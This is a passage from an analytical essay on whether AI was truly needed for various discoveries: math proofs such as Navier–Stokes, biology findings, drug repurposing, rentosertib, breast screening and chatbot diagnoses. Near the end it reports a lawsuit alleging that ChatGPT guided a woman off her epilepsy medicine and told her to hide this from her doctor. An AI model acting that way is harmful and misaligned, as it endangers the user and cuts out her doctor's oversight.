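| Notable conjectures (AI Impacts) | 0.7% | 144 years | 9.7 |
| Privately held exploits (RAND) | 5.7% | 17 years | 7.6 |
| Reported flaws in popular software (Herr and colleagues, upper estimate) | 20% | 4.5 years | 4.0 |
| 0.5 a year | 39% | 2 years | 2.0 |
| 3 a year, as in a crowded race | 95% | 4 months | 0.3 |

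For software flaws, unlike theorems, it matters who the second discoverer is. Suppose the rate of 0.5 a year consists of 0.4 for defenders and 0.1 for attackers. An attacker would then have been first one time in five, with about an 8% chance of this happening within the first year. Now suppose better tools triple both rates. The expected wait falls from 24 months to eight, so the acceleration shrinks, but the chance that an attacker gets there first within a year roughly doubles, to 16%. The prospect of early rediscovery can therefore make a flaw more urgent to fix, even though it makes an early proof of a theorem less valuable.

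The rate is seldom constant. A flaw that survived for 27 years, like the one Mythos found in OpenBSD, almost certainly didn't have a discovery rate of 0.5 per year over that time, since its chance of lasting so long would be about one in 700,000. At RAND's rate, the chance is about 20%. But those years came before anyone had models like Mythos, and an auditor needs the rate from April 2026 onwards. News also changes the rate, because people search harder once they hear that a result is close.

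### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asked whether the speed of a flow that starts out smooth can grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A rival team had published closely related results about half a day earlier.

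The rivals were Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating privately. The dates below come from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) and The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). Lean is a program that checks proofs. The Euler equations describe a fluid without friction.

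| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force | |
| 22 August | Verify the proof in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears rumours and sets agents to work |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to an OpenAI mathematician | Asks for details and offers computing power |
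| 5 September | | Agents reach the Navier–Stokes proof after 88 hours |
| 7 September | Publish, shortly before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Publishes |
| 20 November | Release blowup proofs with no outside force | |

OpenAI's effort was prompted partly by a false rumour that two Millennium Prize Problems had been resolved. The rivals had solved the Euler problem with a force, not Navier–Stokes. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been curious whether its own model "could do it too". The two efforts were therefore not independent in Ogburn and Thomas's sense, because one prompted the other.

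It is less clear whether any mathematics passed between them. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the rivals' work before publication. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's Codex, among other tools, and OpenAI says it cannot rule out, though it thinks it unlikely, that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. In OpenAI's favour, it gave different groups of agents all the official variants of the problem, and along the way the agents solved the version of the Euler problem with no outside force, which the pair had not solved.

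Without the rumour, OpenAI would probably still have tried its new model on famous problems before long, though possibly not until October. It had just seen the model's results improve sharply, and Tao (2026), a mathematician who has followed the problem closely, wrote on 3 September that a mainly AI-generated solution was increasingly realistic.

The best guide to how long a proof would have taken without OpenAI's is what its rivals did next. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reports that by 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations blow up with no outside force. Zero force counts as a smooth force, so this proof also settles the prize problem. It came 76 days after OpenAI's.

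Eleven weeks is a rough estimate of the acceleration. OpenAI's announcement may have sped the rivals up by showing that a blowup existed or by giving them a reason to hurry. It may also have slowed them down, since they had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes in early September and might have finished the forced problem first if it had still been open. Even so, the claim that the proof needed OpenAI's model is weak unless somebody needed the proof before the end of November, and Tao had noted that the problem's importance is not in its direct physical applications.

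The same evidence does not show that the proof would have been found without AI, because the rival effort also used AI heavily. To test whether AI was needed at all, the auditor has to look at what people had done without it.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation and to his later work with Diego Córdoba, which the two did without AI. They stacked infinitely many smooth solutions into a cascade that blows up. By 2023 they had a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but adding up the layers left them with a rough force, and the prize problem required a smooth one. Both AI-assisted teams closed that gap. The European Mathematical Society (2026) also describes OpenAI's solution as closely related to a strategy that Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested.

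The remaining gap had been open for about three years. At a rate of 0.5 solutions a year, it would have stayed open that long with a probability of 22%, so it is quite possible that people would have closed it in about two more years, though a longer wait is somewhat more likely. Few people were working on this approach, but it was attracting attention. Howlett (2026) wrote in June, in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*, that new results suggested "a more human path forward". When OpenAI announced its proof, Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta, "It would have been nice to do this ourselves".

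In the same week, as Tao noted, a third team using another route released a promising candidate for an Euler blowup, though not yet a rigorous proof. Tao called their paper "relatively AI-light" because it used language models mainly for secondary tasks such as reviewing the literature, but the team found its candidate with a neural network trained to satisfy the equations. Whether that route counts as "without AI" depends on whether the claim is about language models or machine learning in general.

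At the historical rate for notable conjectures, the chance that a second solution turns up within any given 76 days is about one in 700, so luck does not explain why three groups converged on the same area of mathematics. They shared earlier human work and better tools, and two of them had heard the same rumour. When several shared causes lead groups towards a result at the same time, the result is likely to come soon even if any one group drops out.

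### The DNA pattern in viruses

The second dispute concerns a result that another team says it already had. In September 2026, Anthropic said that AI agents at its biology lab had discovered an unusual DNA pattern in the genetic code of viruses (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). The pattern resembles CRISPR, the repeated DNA that bacteria use to recognise viruses and that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

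Anthropic presented the discovery of a viral DNA pattern as one that its AI, Claude, made independently. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the discovery was new. He said that his unpublished doctoral work had described the pattern first, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he also said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched it.

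Either objection could be right without the other. If Mestre's team found the pattern first, the claim that nobody would have found it without Anthropic's agents is false, even if the agents never encountered the team's work. A dated draft of the thesis would settle whether the team found it first.

The agents could still have brought the finding to other biologists sooner. The acceleration would be the time until the Copenhagen team published. The constant-rate model is a poor way to estimate that time, because a finished result in a thesis is much closer to publication than an idea nobody has had. If the thesis was due in six months, the agents saved other biologists at most about six months.

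The objection about sharing concerns whether the agents found the pattern independently. The team's work could have reached them only if Anthropic had trained the model on the team's conversations or given the agents access to them. An auditor would want the dates of those conversations, the account's data-use settings, the model's training data cutoff and the agents' logs. The best test would be a rerun with a version of the model trained before the first conversation. If that version also finds the pattern, the shared research wasn't needed. The auditor would learn less from a failure, since an older model may simply be weaker.

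The sharing also complicates Mestre's side of the comparison. If his team used Claude to reach the result, and not just to discuss or write up what it already knew, both routes to the discovery involved AI. Anthropic's agents would still not have been needed, but whether the discovery required AI of any kind would remain an open question.

### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini model that propose and rank scientific hypotheses. In the most publicised test, José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it a question that his team had spent years answering. The team had found identical pieces of DNA, of a kind that moves between bacteria inside virus-like shells, in very different species of bacteria, and he asked how they got there. After two days, the system's top-ranked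 hypothesis was that the DNA picks up tails from a variety of viruses, and each tail lets it enter different hosts. Penadés's team had already found this but had not yet published it.

Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not. No leak was needed, though, because much of the answer was already in print. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told *New Scientist*. In 2023 his team had published a paper whose title says that a family of these elements "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature" (a bacteriophage is a virus that infects bacteria), and the co-scientist received that paper. The magazine reported in March 2025 that the researchers had at first thought the elements could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell, so the remaining step was to drop that limit.

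The earlier publications that helped the AI make its achievement smaller but not negligible, since experts who knew the same paper had taken time to see past the limit. Those publications also raised the rate at which people would have found the answer, because any specialist who read them could have combined the pieces.

The co-scientist did not accelerate this discovery, because the team had already made it. Some commentators compared the system's two days with the team's years of work, but those years included finding the elements, working out that they steal tails and confirming the hypothesis with experiments, none of which the system did. To estimate how much time it could have saved, someone would have to give it only what was in print on an earlier date, such as the day before the 2023 paper appeared, and see whether it still ranked the right idea near the top. Even if it did, it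 would have saved only the time the team spent on wrong ideas.

### What a count can prove

In each of these disputes, the auditor has to guess how long one result would have taken without the AI system. Counting many results removes some of the guessing, because the rate in earlier years shows roughly how many would have been found without it.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. The previous record for a whole year was four, and the total from 1992 to 2025 was below 32.

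The size of the excess depends a little on the baseline:

| Baseline | Expected in six months | Excess | Share of the 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average pace of 1992 to 2025 | Under 0.5 | More than 31 | Over 98% |
| The record year's pace | 2 | 30 | 94% |
| The record year's whole total | 4 | 28 | 88% |

Chance can't explain this. If the true average were four every six months and problems were solved independently, the probability of 32 or more would be far below one in a trillion. One method may solve several problems at once, as happened with the fluid equations, so the solutions aren't independent. But even if the 32 came from only ten separate breakthroughs, ten in six months would be well above the record.

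The excess shows that something changed, and the next step is to check how much of the excess is due to AI. djbinder describes the recent solutions as the work of AIs or of people with heavy AI assistance. The most famous is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge produced in November with internal Claude models. An auditor should check each of the 32 solutions, because "assistance" can mean that the model produced the central argument, supplied one lemma or built a search program. For AI to explain the whole excess, no more than about two to four of the 32 can have come from people working without it. If a dozen did, mathematicians must also have sped up for some other reason.

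A high share of AI credits would not by itself show that the solutions depended on AI. If every mathematician used AI but the total had stayed at one or two a year, every solution would carry an AI credit, though possibly none would have depended on it. The credits and the rise in the total are stronger evidence together than either is alone.

Several rival explanations deserve a check:

- **Late bookkeeping.** Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, although people had solved some of them years before. A count should therefore use the date of the proof. This matters much less for the 100 most-discussed problems, since few people overlook a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
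- **A biased list.** Solving a problem makes people write about it. If the ranking included papers from the second half of 2026, it would favour the problems that had just fallen. The cure is to freeze the list before the period begins.
- **Easy targets.** AI might be good only at finding counterexamples, which a computer can search for. djbinder found the opposite of what this predicts: among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.
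- **Wrong proofs.** A few will fail. But of the 372 results that OpenAI released in one day in October, the company had withdrawn only three by the time of Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*.
- **Money and attention.** OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes alone, and the companies chose famous problems on purpose. Some of the excess must come from this effort.

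The last of these is the hardest to dismiss, and it resembles the problem with Mythos and its usage credits. But the same money is unlikely to have bought 30 more solutions from mathematicians in six months, if only because there aren't enough specialists to hire. Not all the results were expensive, either. Leech and colleagues estimate that those in the October release cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 each in computing. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get them, with a success rate of about 9%, and a fair account of the cost would include the failed attempts.

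So the count is strong evidence that most of these problems would not have been solved in 2026 without AI, but much weaker evidence of how long they would otherwise have stayed open. If roughly 100 such problems were open at a time and fewer than one was solved each year, the average wait at the old pace was over a century, which fits the AI Impacts estimate. But AI probably solved first the problems that people had nearly solved already, as with Navier–Stokes, and those would have had much shorter waits than the average. If so, some of the extra solutions would have come within the next few years anyway, and one sign of this would be a drop in the number of solutions once the nearly solved problems run out.

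The count also doesn't show which two to four of the 32 would have been solved anyway, just as a trial's totals don't show which teams needed AI. It doesn't support claims about a single company's model either. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had systems solving famous problems that autumn, and if one leading model can produce a result for a few hundred dollars, the next one can probably do so a few months later.

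## Claims that AI found treatments or saved patients

A proof is finished once mathematicians have checked it, but a treatment requires several more steps after somebody has the idea. Researchers have to choose a target, usually a protein that helps to drive the disease, find a molecule that acts on it, and show in trials that the molecule helps. A doctor then has to give it to someone who needs it. AI may be needed for one of these steps and not for the others.

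If a result at one step needed AI, so did everything that depended on it, however much work people did afterwards. But the time AI saves at one step can be lost waiting for the next. If an AI delivers a molecule in March and the trial can't start until September, a human team that would have finished in August would not have delayed anyone's treatment. So the deadline for each step is the date the next step was ready to use its result.

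| Link | Baricitinib for Covid-19 | Rentosertib for lung scarring |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Researchers chose it while exploring an AI-assisted database | Software ranked it first, using filters that researchers set |
| Molecule | Already on sale for arthritis | Software proposed structures; chemists made and tested them |
| Trials | Succeeded | Phase 3 under way |
| Patients | Treated since 2020 | Only trial participants so far |

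### Baricitinib

Baricitinib is a pill that Eli Lilly sells for rheumatoid arthritis. It blocks Janus kinases (JAKs), enzymes that relay inflammatory signals. On 4 February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI, a London company, proposed it in *The Lancet* as a treatment for the new coronavirus. They argued that it might keep the virus out of lung cells, and soon added that it could also calm the inflammation that was killing patients.

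*Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021) is BenevolentAI's own account of its search. The company had a knowledge graph, a database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases. Nearly 20% of those links came only from software that extracts them from scientific papers. The software added about 40,000 links from recent coronavirus research. The researchers then explored networks of related proteins and noticed a cluster involved in endocytosis, the process by which cells take in material from their surface, including viruses. They searched the graph for approved drugs that act on both this cluster and inflammatory signalling, and found 16. They chose baricitinib and ruled out the others mainly by estimating whether a normal dose would be strong enough. The search took 48 hours and, according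 to the paper, involved "considerable guidance" from human intuition and knowledge.

The main facts had already been published. *Recent progress in discovery of novel AAK1 inhibitors* notes that another group reported in 2016 that baricitinib strongly inhibits AAK1, one of the enzymes that control endocytosis. According to *Knowledge Graphs for COVID-19*, researchers had also shown that sunitinib and erlotinib, two cancer drugs that act on the same enzymes, make many viruses less infectious. A virologist who knew both results could have made the connection, although BenevolentAI seems to have been the first to publish it.

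Other doctors arrived at the same family of drugs through simpler reasoning. In Wuhan, a 43-patient trial of the JAK inhibitor ruxolitinib enrolled its first patients on 9 February, five days after the *Lancet* letter. The drug was meant to reduce inflammation, a rationale that required no theory about how the virus enters cells. Novartis announced a larger trial of ruxolitinib in early April, and researchers in Brazil later tested a third JAK inhibitor, tofacitinib.

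The trials of baricitinib showed that it works, though less dramatically than the first reports suggested:

| Study | Baricitinib compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verona, not randomised | Similar patients who didn't receive it | Deaths 95% lower, as Smith and colleagues report it |
| ACTT-2, 1,033 patients | Placebo, with the antiviral remdesivir in both groups | Deaths 35% lower, but the margin of error included no effect |
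| COV-BARRIER, 1,525 patients | Placebo, with standard care in both groups | 62 of 764 died, against 100 of 761 |
| ACTT-4 | The steroid dexamethasone, with remdesivir in both groups | Stopped early because a difference was unlikely to emerge |
| RECOVERY, 8,156 patients | Usual care | Deaths 13% lower |

In ACTT-2, patients who needed high-flow oxygen or a breathing mask recovered in a median of 10 days with baricitinib and 18 without it. The benefit was smaller in RECOVERY partly because almost all its patients were also taking steroids.

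None of these trials shows whether baricitinib helped by blocking the virus, as BenevolentAI originally proposed, or only by reducing inflammation. Smith and colleagues find it "tempting to speculate" that the antiviral effect mattered. The Brazilian trial of tofacitinib is evidence against this. Tofacitinib was not among the 16 drugs that the graph returned, yet 18% of patients who took it died or developed respiratory failure, compared with 29% on placebo. But Novartis's trial of ruxolitinib, a related drug, found no benefit. By the company's figures, baricitinib binds AAK1 about 270 times as strongly as ruxolitinib does, so BenevolentAI may have been right to choose baricitinib over related drugs for its antiviral effect. However, the patients in the ruxolitinib trial were also less ill, which could equally explain why the drug showed no benefit.

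Doctors would almost certainly have tried baricitinib without BenevolentAI. It was an approved JAK inhibitor that hospitals already stocked, and doctors were testing drugs that competed with it. It is less clear when a large trial would have started. Lilly, which owned baricitinib, agreed with the US government on 10 April to put it into ACTT-2, which enrolled its first patients in May. That trial needed BenevolentAI's proposal only if nobody else would have made a convincing case by about 10 April. Someone might have, but two months is a short time, and the trial could easily have tested ruxolitinib instead.

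The next trial in the same government series began in August. If baricitinib had been tested in that trial instead, its emergency authorisation would have slipped from November 2020 to about February 2021. A reasonable estimate is therefore that authorisation came between zero and six months sooner, with three months a plausible middle. That could have been very valuable, because those three months included the deadliest winter of the pandemic in the United States. For every 1,000 hospital patients treated, the drug prevented about 50 deaths at the rate in COV-BARRIER, or about 12 at the rate in RECOVERY.

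AI therefore probably sped up the treatment of Covid-19, but baricitinib would almost certainly have reached these patients eventually without it. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, a 2026 review, similarly describes the AI as speeding up the generation of a hypothesis that others then had to test. Even for that step, nobody has published a test in which pharmacologists repeat the search with an ordinary drug database.

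### Rentosertib

AI played a larger part in developing rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), which gradually scars and stiffens the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper et al., 2024) describes how Insilico Medicine developed the drug. A program called PandaOmics analysed data from patients' tissue, papers, grants and trial records to rank possible targets, and an enzyme called TNIK came first. A second program, Chemistry42, ran 30 generative models to propose molecules that would block TNIK.

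People made important choices at both steps. They restricted the search for targets to one class of enzymes and told the chemistry program which part of TNIK the molecule should fit. Chemists then made the most promising compounds. The first good ones bound tightly to TNIK, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the team had to improve them. The team took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to naming a drug candidate.

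TNIK was a new target for IPF, but that is weaker evidence of AI's importance than it sounds, because the researchers had removed well-studied targets from the list. Insilico had tested its software by training it on older data and checking whether it could predict which targets drug companies later pursued. Success on that test suggests the software finds promising targets early, but also that other companies would have reached many of them on their own.

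There were other routes to TNIK. Researchers in Japan had developed a TNIK inhibitor, NCB-0846, as a possible cancer drug. Sugano, Masuda and colleagues (2020) reported in *Pharmacological blockage of transforming growth factor-β signalling* that it blocks one of the main signals behind scarring, and another group later found that it reduced liver scarring in mice. Ren and colleagues argue that NCB-0846 affects too many other enzymes and may harm cells at useful doses, but they made a rival drug. If they are right, the case that AI was needed is stronger for the molecule than for the target.

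The main clinical evidence comes from a phase 2a trial published in 2025, an early test of safety with a first look at whether the drug works. Doctors at 22 sites in China randomly assigned 71 patients to placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. According to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, side effects were about as common in every group. The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath:

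| Group | Patients | Average change at 12 weeks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 mL | +10.9 to +185.9 |
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 mL | −116.1 to +75.6 |

The difference of about 119 mL would matter to patients if it lasted. But a rough calculation from the two intervals gives a 95% range for the difference of about −10 to +250 mL, which just includes zero. The groups were also so small that one odd measurement could shift the result. One placebo patient's readings differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment, and an error of that size would move the average of 17 people by about 35 mL.

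In *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*, Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist not involved in the trial, told Saintsing that Insilico had followed a standard industry process despite its new software. He was also concerned that rentosertib gave no extra benefit to patients already taking one of the two drugs then available. Insilico describes the trend in those patients as similar to the overall result, but the subgroups were too small to show which view is correct.

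There are no results yet from a larger trial. In July 2026 Insilico Medicine announced a phase 3 trial that will compare rentosertib with placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks (Insilico Medicine, 2026), and the first patient had received a dose by early September (Insilico Medicine, 2026). A Chinese-language release from the company (英矽智能, 2026) reports that six ageing clocks, which estimate biological age from measurements such as blood proteins, showed a reversal of ageing. Such a reversal doesn't show that patients with IPF breathe better or live longer.

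The claim that AI gave these patients an effective treatment is therefore premature. Even a successful phase 3 trial would leave it partly untested, because comparing a drug with placebo shows whether the drug works, not whether finding it required AI. Testing that would require a comparison with a team that set out to treat the same disease with the same budget but without the software. A cheaper test would give both teams TNIK as the target and compare the molecules they had after 18 months.

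Insilico instead compares itself with the industry, where it says early drug discovery usually takes two and a half to four years. If that comparison is fair, the project would have saved between one and two and a half years. But projects differ, and this one had an advantage because scientists had already published TNIK's structure and several molecules that block it. Testing in people has also taken far longer than the discovery. Volunteers first took rentosertib in late 2021, and the phase 3 trial will run until at least late 2027. Meanwhile, a conventional programme has produced a third approved drug for IPF, nerandomilast, which *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* lists alongside the two older ones.

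Success rates across many drugs would be better evidence than one drug's story. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that few AI-discovered drugs have reached trials. The ones that have reached trials tend to do better than usual in phase 1, which mostly tests safety, but the advantage may not last into later phases. One of the best-known, Verge Genomics' candidate for the nerve disease ALS, got no further than an early trial.

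Neither drug tells us much about how strictly chatbots should refuse questions about biology, because both companies used specialised tools of their own.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Screening is much easier to audit than drug discovery, because the same task comes up thousands of times and researchers can choose at random when to use AI. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) did this with almost 106,000 women in Sweden's public screening programme.

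In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. In the other, a program called Transpara scored each scan for risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that scans with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two, and that the radiologists could also see the program's findings. The trial compares two radiologists with one or two radiologists helped by AI. It does not compare radiologists with AI working alone, and it can't separate the benefit of sorting the scans from the benefit of marking suspicious areas.

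The researchers have published the results in stages, the latest in January 2026:

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, first 80,033 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, whole trial | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

An interval cancer is one found between a clear scan and the next screening appointment. These cancers tend to be more dangerous, so a fall in their number is better evidence of benefit than a rise in detection. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, points out that the 12% fall was not statistically significant. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was not appreciably worse, and it did. Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading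 to do, without a significant rise in false alarms.

This is far better evidence than any announcement about a single patient. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the early lead in detection fell just short of statistical significance, but the larger sample confirmed it. Two other studies, neither randomised, found that AI raised detection by 17% and 18%, compared with 29% in MASAI.

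As with any trial, the totals don't show which women benefited. Radiologists found about 340 cancers in the AI group, roughly 75 more than they would have found by the usual method. If AI support never causes a radiologist to miss a cancer, 22% of the 340 detections depended on it. The true share may be higher, since a second radiologist would probably have caught a few of the cancers that a single radiologist missed after the AI gave a low score.

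A different design can identify some of the women. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score could send a scan for discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The hospital therefore knows which cancers only the AI flagged. In MASAI, the radiologists could see the AI's marks, so even they may not know what they would have noticed without those marks.

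Finding a woman's cancer also doesn't necessarily save her life. Without AI, some of the 75 women would have felt a lump a few months later and recovered anyway, and others would have had their cancer found at the next screening. A few may have had cancers that would never have troubled them. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings (interval cancers). If both figures are right, only roughly one in seven of the extra detections replaced a cancer that would have appeared before the next screening. MASAI has no reported results on deaths, and it would take many more years to establish whether fewer women died.

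The result supports a claim about this kind of AI used in this way, but probably not one about Transpara in particular. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that a newer version of the program and two rival products distinguished Norwegian women with cancer from those without it about equally well. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. Both versions gave the highest score to about 45% of interval cancers.

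### One patient and a chatbot

Claims that a chatbot saved someone usually have no comparison group. One of the better-documented cases is Nadav Mendelson, a 37-year-old Israeli who trains in CrossFit and developed severe rib pain. *הרופא סירב לבדוק את מה שצ'אט GPT הציע* (הדר, 2026), on the news site ynet, reported that staff at an urgent care centre, a health-fund clinic and the emergency department of Ichilov hospital in Tel Aviv all thought he had a muscle problem. Throughout, ChatGPT kept suggesting that doctors rule out a blood clot in the lung. A doctor at a fourth place, Rambam hospital in Haifa, investigated further and found a clot. The headline of וואלה's *הרופאים שלחו אותו הביתה* (2026) credits ChatGPT with helping to save his life.

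The chatbot was right when three sets of professionals were apparently wrong, which deserves to be taken seriously. Whether Mendelson needed it depends on the alternatives:

| Alternative source | Why it might have been enough | What an auditor should check |
|---|---|---|
| The Rambam doctor | Doctors learn to consider a clot when a patient has unexplained chest pain | Whether the doctor heard about ChatGPT's suggestion before ordering the tests |
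| The first three places | He might have gone back when the pain continued | Their notes, and whether anyone had already considered a clot |
| Mendelson himself | A person in severe pain may keep looking for help anyway | When he decided to go to Rambam, and why |
| A search engine or another chatbot | Health websites list clots among the causes of such pain | What they return for the words he typed |

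The Rambam doctor is the strongest alternative to ChatGPT, since emergency doctors often worry about clots and have standard tests for them. ChatGPT may have helped most by persuading Mendelson not to accept the earlier answers. If he would have stayed at home without it, he did need it, even though the doctor could have thought of a clot unaided. The timestamped chat log would help settle this. It would also show how many other illnesses ChatGPT had suggested, which matters because a chatbot that mentions clots to everyone with chest pain will sometimes be right.

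"Saved his life" is a stronger claim than "led to the diagnosis". Doctors often put the death rate for an untreated clot in the lung at up to 30%, an old figure that is probably too high for a fit man of 37. If the rate was 30% and there was a 50% chance that nobody would have found the clot without ChatGPT, the probability that he would have died without ChatGPT is 15%.

In OpenAI's *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026), Lauren Bannon says the chatbot suggested Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid gland. A blood test supported this, and follow-up scans and a biopsy revealed thyroid cancer. She may well owe the early discovery to ChatGPT, but it had suggested a different disease, and doctors found the cancer.

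### The patients who were misled

Even a perfect audit of Mendelson's case would not show whether people should consult chatbots about their health. Weinstock (2026), in *Should I Talk to ChatGPT Like It's My Doctor?*, cites OpenAI's figure that 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day. If one in a million of them had an experience like Mendelson's each day, there would be more than 14,000 such stories a year. Those stories would look the same whether there were just as many disasters or ten times as many.

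Some harmful cases do become public. גואטה (2026) reports in *אל תספרי לרופא* that the parents of a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle are suing OpenAI, alleging that she died after following ChatGPT's plan for stopping her epilepsy medicine. They say it told her to hide the plan from her doctor. OpenAI responded that its newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention.

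Nobody knows how many people chatbots have misled. Someone who is wrongly told that a pain is harmless may recover without learning of the mistake, or may die before telling anyone about the conversation. A doctor who diagnoses a cancer late has little reason to ask whether a chatbot had explained away the first symptoms. Wrong answers also lead people to have unnecessary scans or spend weeks worrying about a disease they don't have, and few newspapers would report that.

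Doctors can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which patients to count. *When AI Gives Dead-End Medical Cases Another Look* (Hembree, 2026) describes how researchers at Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI used AI to re-examine 376 children's unsolved cases of rare disease. They confirmed 18 diagnoses, or about 5%, and reporting the total lets readers see the failures as well as the successes. Scientists link new genes to diseases every year, which alone makes some old cases solvable, so specialists would have to re-examine the same files without AI to find out how many of the 18 diagnoses needed it.

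An equivalent study of chatbots would follow a random sample of people who ask about a symptom and compare the chatbot's answers with what doctors eventually found. OpenAI has the conversations and hospitals have the diagnoses, but so far the public mostly hears about patients who choose to tell their stories.

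## Why published claims run high

Patients rarely tell a newspaper when a chatbot was wrong, and companies and researchers are similarly selective. Before a claim that AI was needed reaches the public, somebody has chosen which result to announce and what to compare it with, and often somebody else has written a press release. Each of them usually has a reason to make the claim bigger, and most of the inflation doesn't require anyone to lie.

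### Successes without a count of failures

Suppose 1,000 software companies try a useless AI tool for a month. Whenever it reports a serious flaw, the company's usual checks would have found the same flaw by the end of the month. Another 300 companies try a second tool that does help.

| | Useless tool | Useful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that try it | 1,000 | 300 |
| Chance of finding a serious flaw that month without it | 5% | 5% |
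| Chance with it | 5% | 10% |
| Companies that find one | 50 | 30 |
| Finds that needed the tool | 0 | 15 |
| Success stories, if 60% of the finders publish | 30 | 18 |

The useless tool produces more success stories because more companies use it. All 30 stories can be accurate, since each company ran the tool and it reported a real flaw. After a year of use, 46% of the companies will have had at least one such success.

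Adamczewski (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, which introduces a benchmark of open math problems, calls announced AI solutions "a numerator without a denominator" because companies seldom disclose which problems their models failed to solve. *OEIS Open* (2026), which introduces another such benchmark, adds that nobody systematically gives different models the same problems, so a reader can't tell whether another current model would have done as well.

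A published denominator can also mislead. In one project, an AI system and then human experts went through 700 conjectures listed as open in a database, which yielded 13 successes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that 13 in 700 is not a success rate, because some of the 13 were solutions the AI had found in the literature, and nobody had checked that all 700 were really open.

Researchers also leave out failures. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, compared two groups of papers that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. The 76 papers in the first group all claimed that their methods were faster or needed less computation than standard numerical methods. The 60 in the second group used a technique that specialists know to be slower than the standard methods. 80% of the abstracts in the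 first group mentioned how the speed or computation compared, but only 8% in the second did. Only 12% of the papers in the second group mentioned it anywhere.

The contrast is somewhat unfair, because a paper had to report such a comparison to be in the first group. But 12% is low for a fact that any user of the technique would want to know.

### Weak comparisons

McGreivy and Hakim also checked whether the 76 winning papers made fair comparisons. Their two rules were that the comparison should be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and that the standard method should be efficient. The first rule matters because the same standard solver can run hundreds of times faster when set to give a less accurate answer.

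Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods, and the standard method won in seven. One paper's method went from about 1,000 times faster than the standard method to seven times faster, and another's went from 1,000 times faster to ten times slower. For these tests, they picked mainly well-known papers on fairly simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the field. Their search for papers ended in April 2023.

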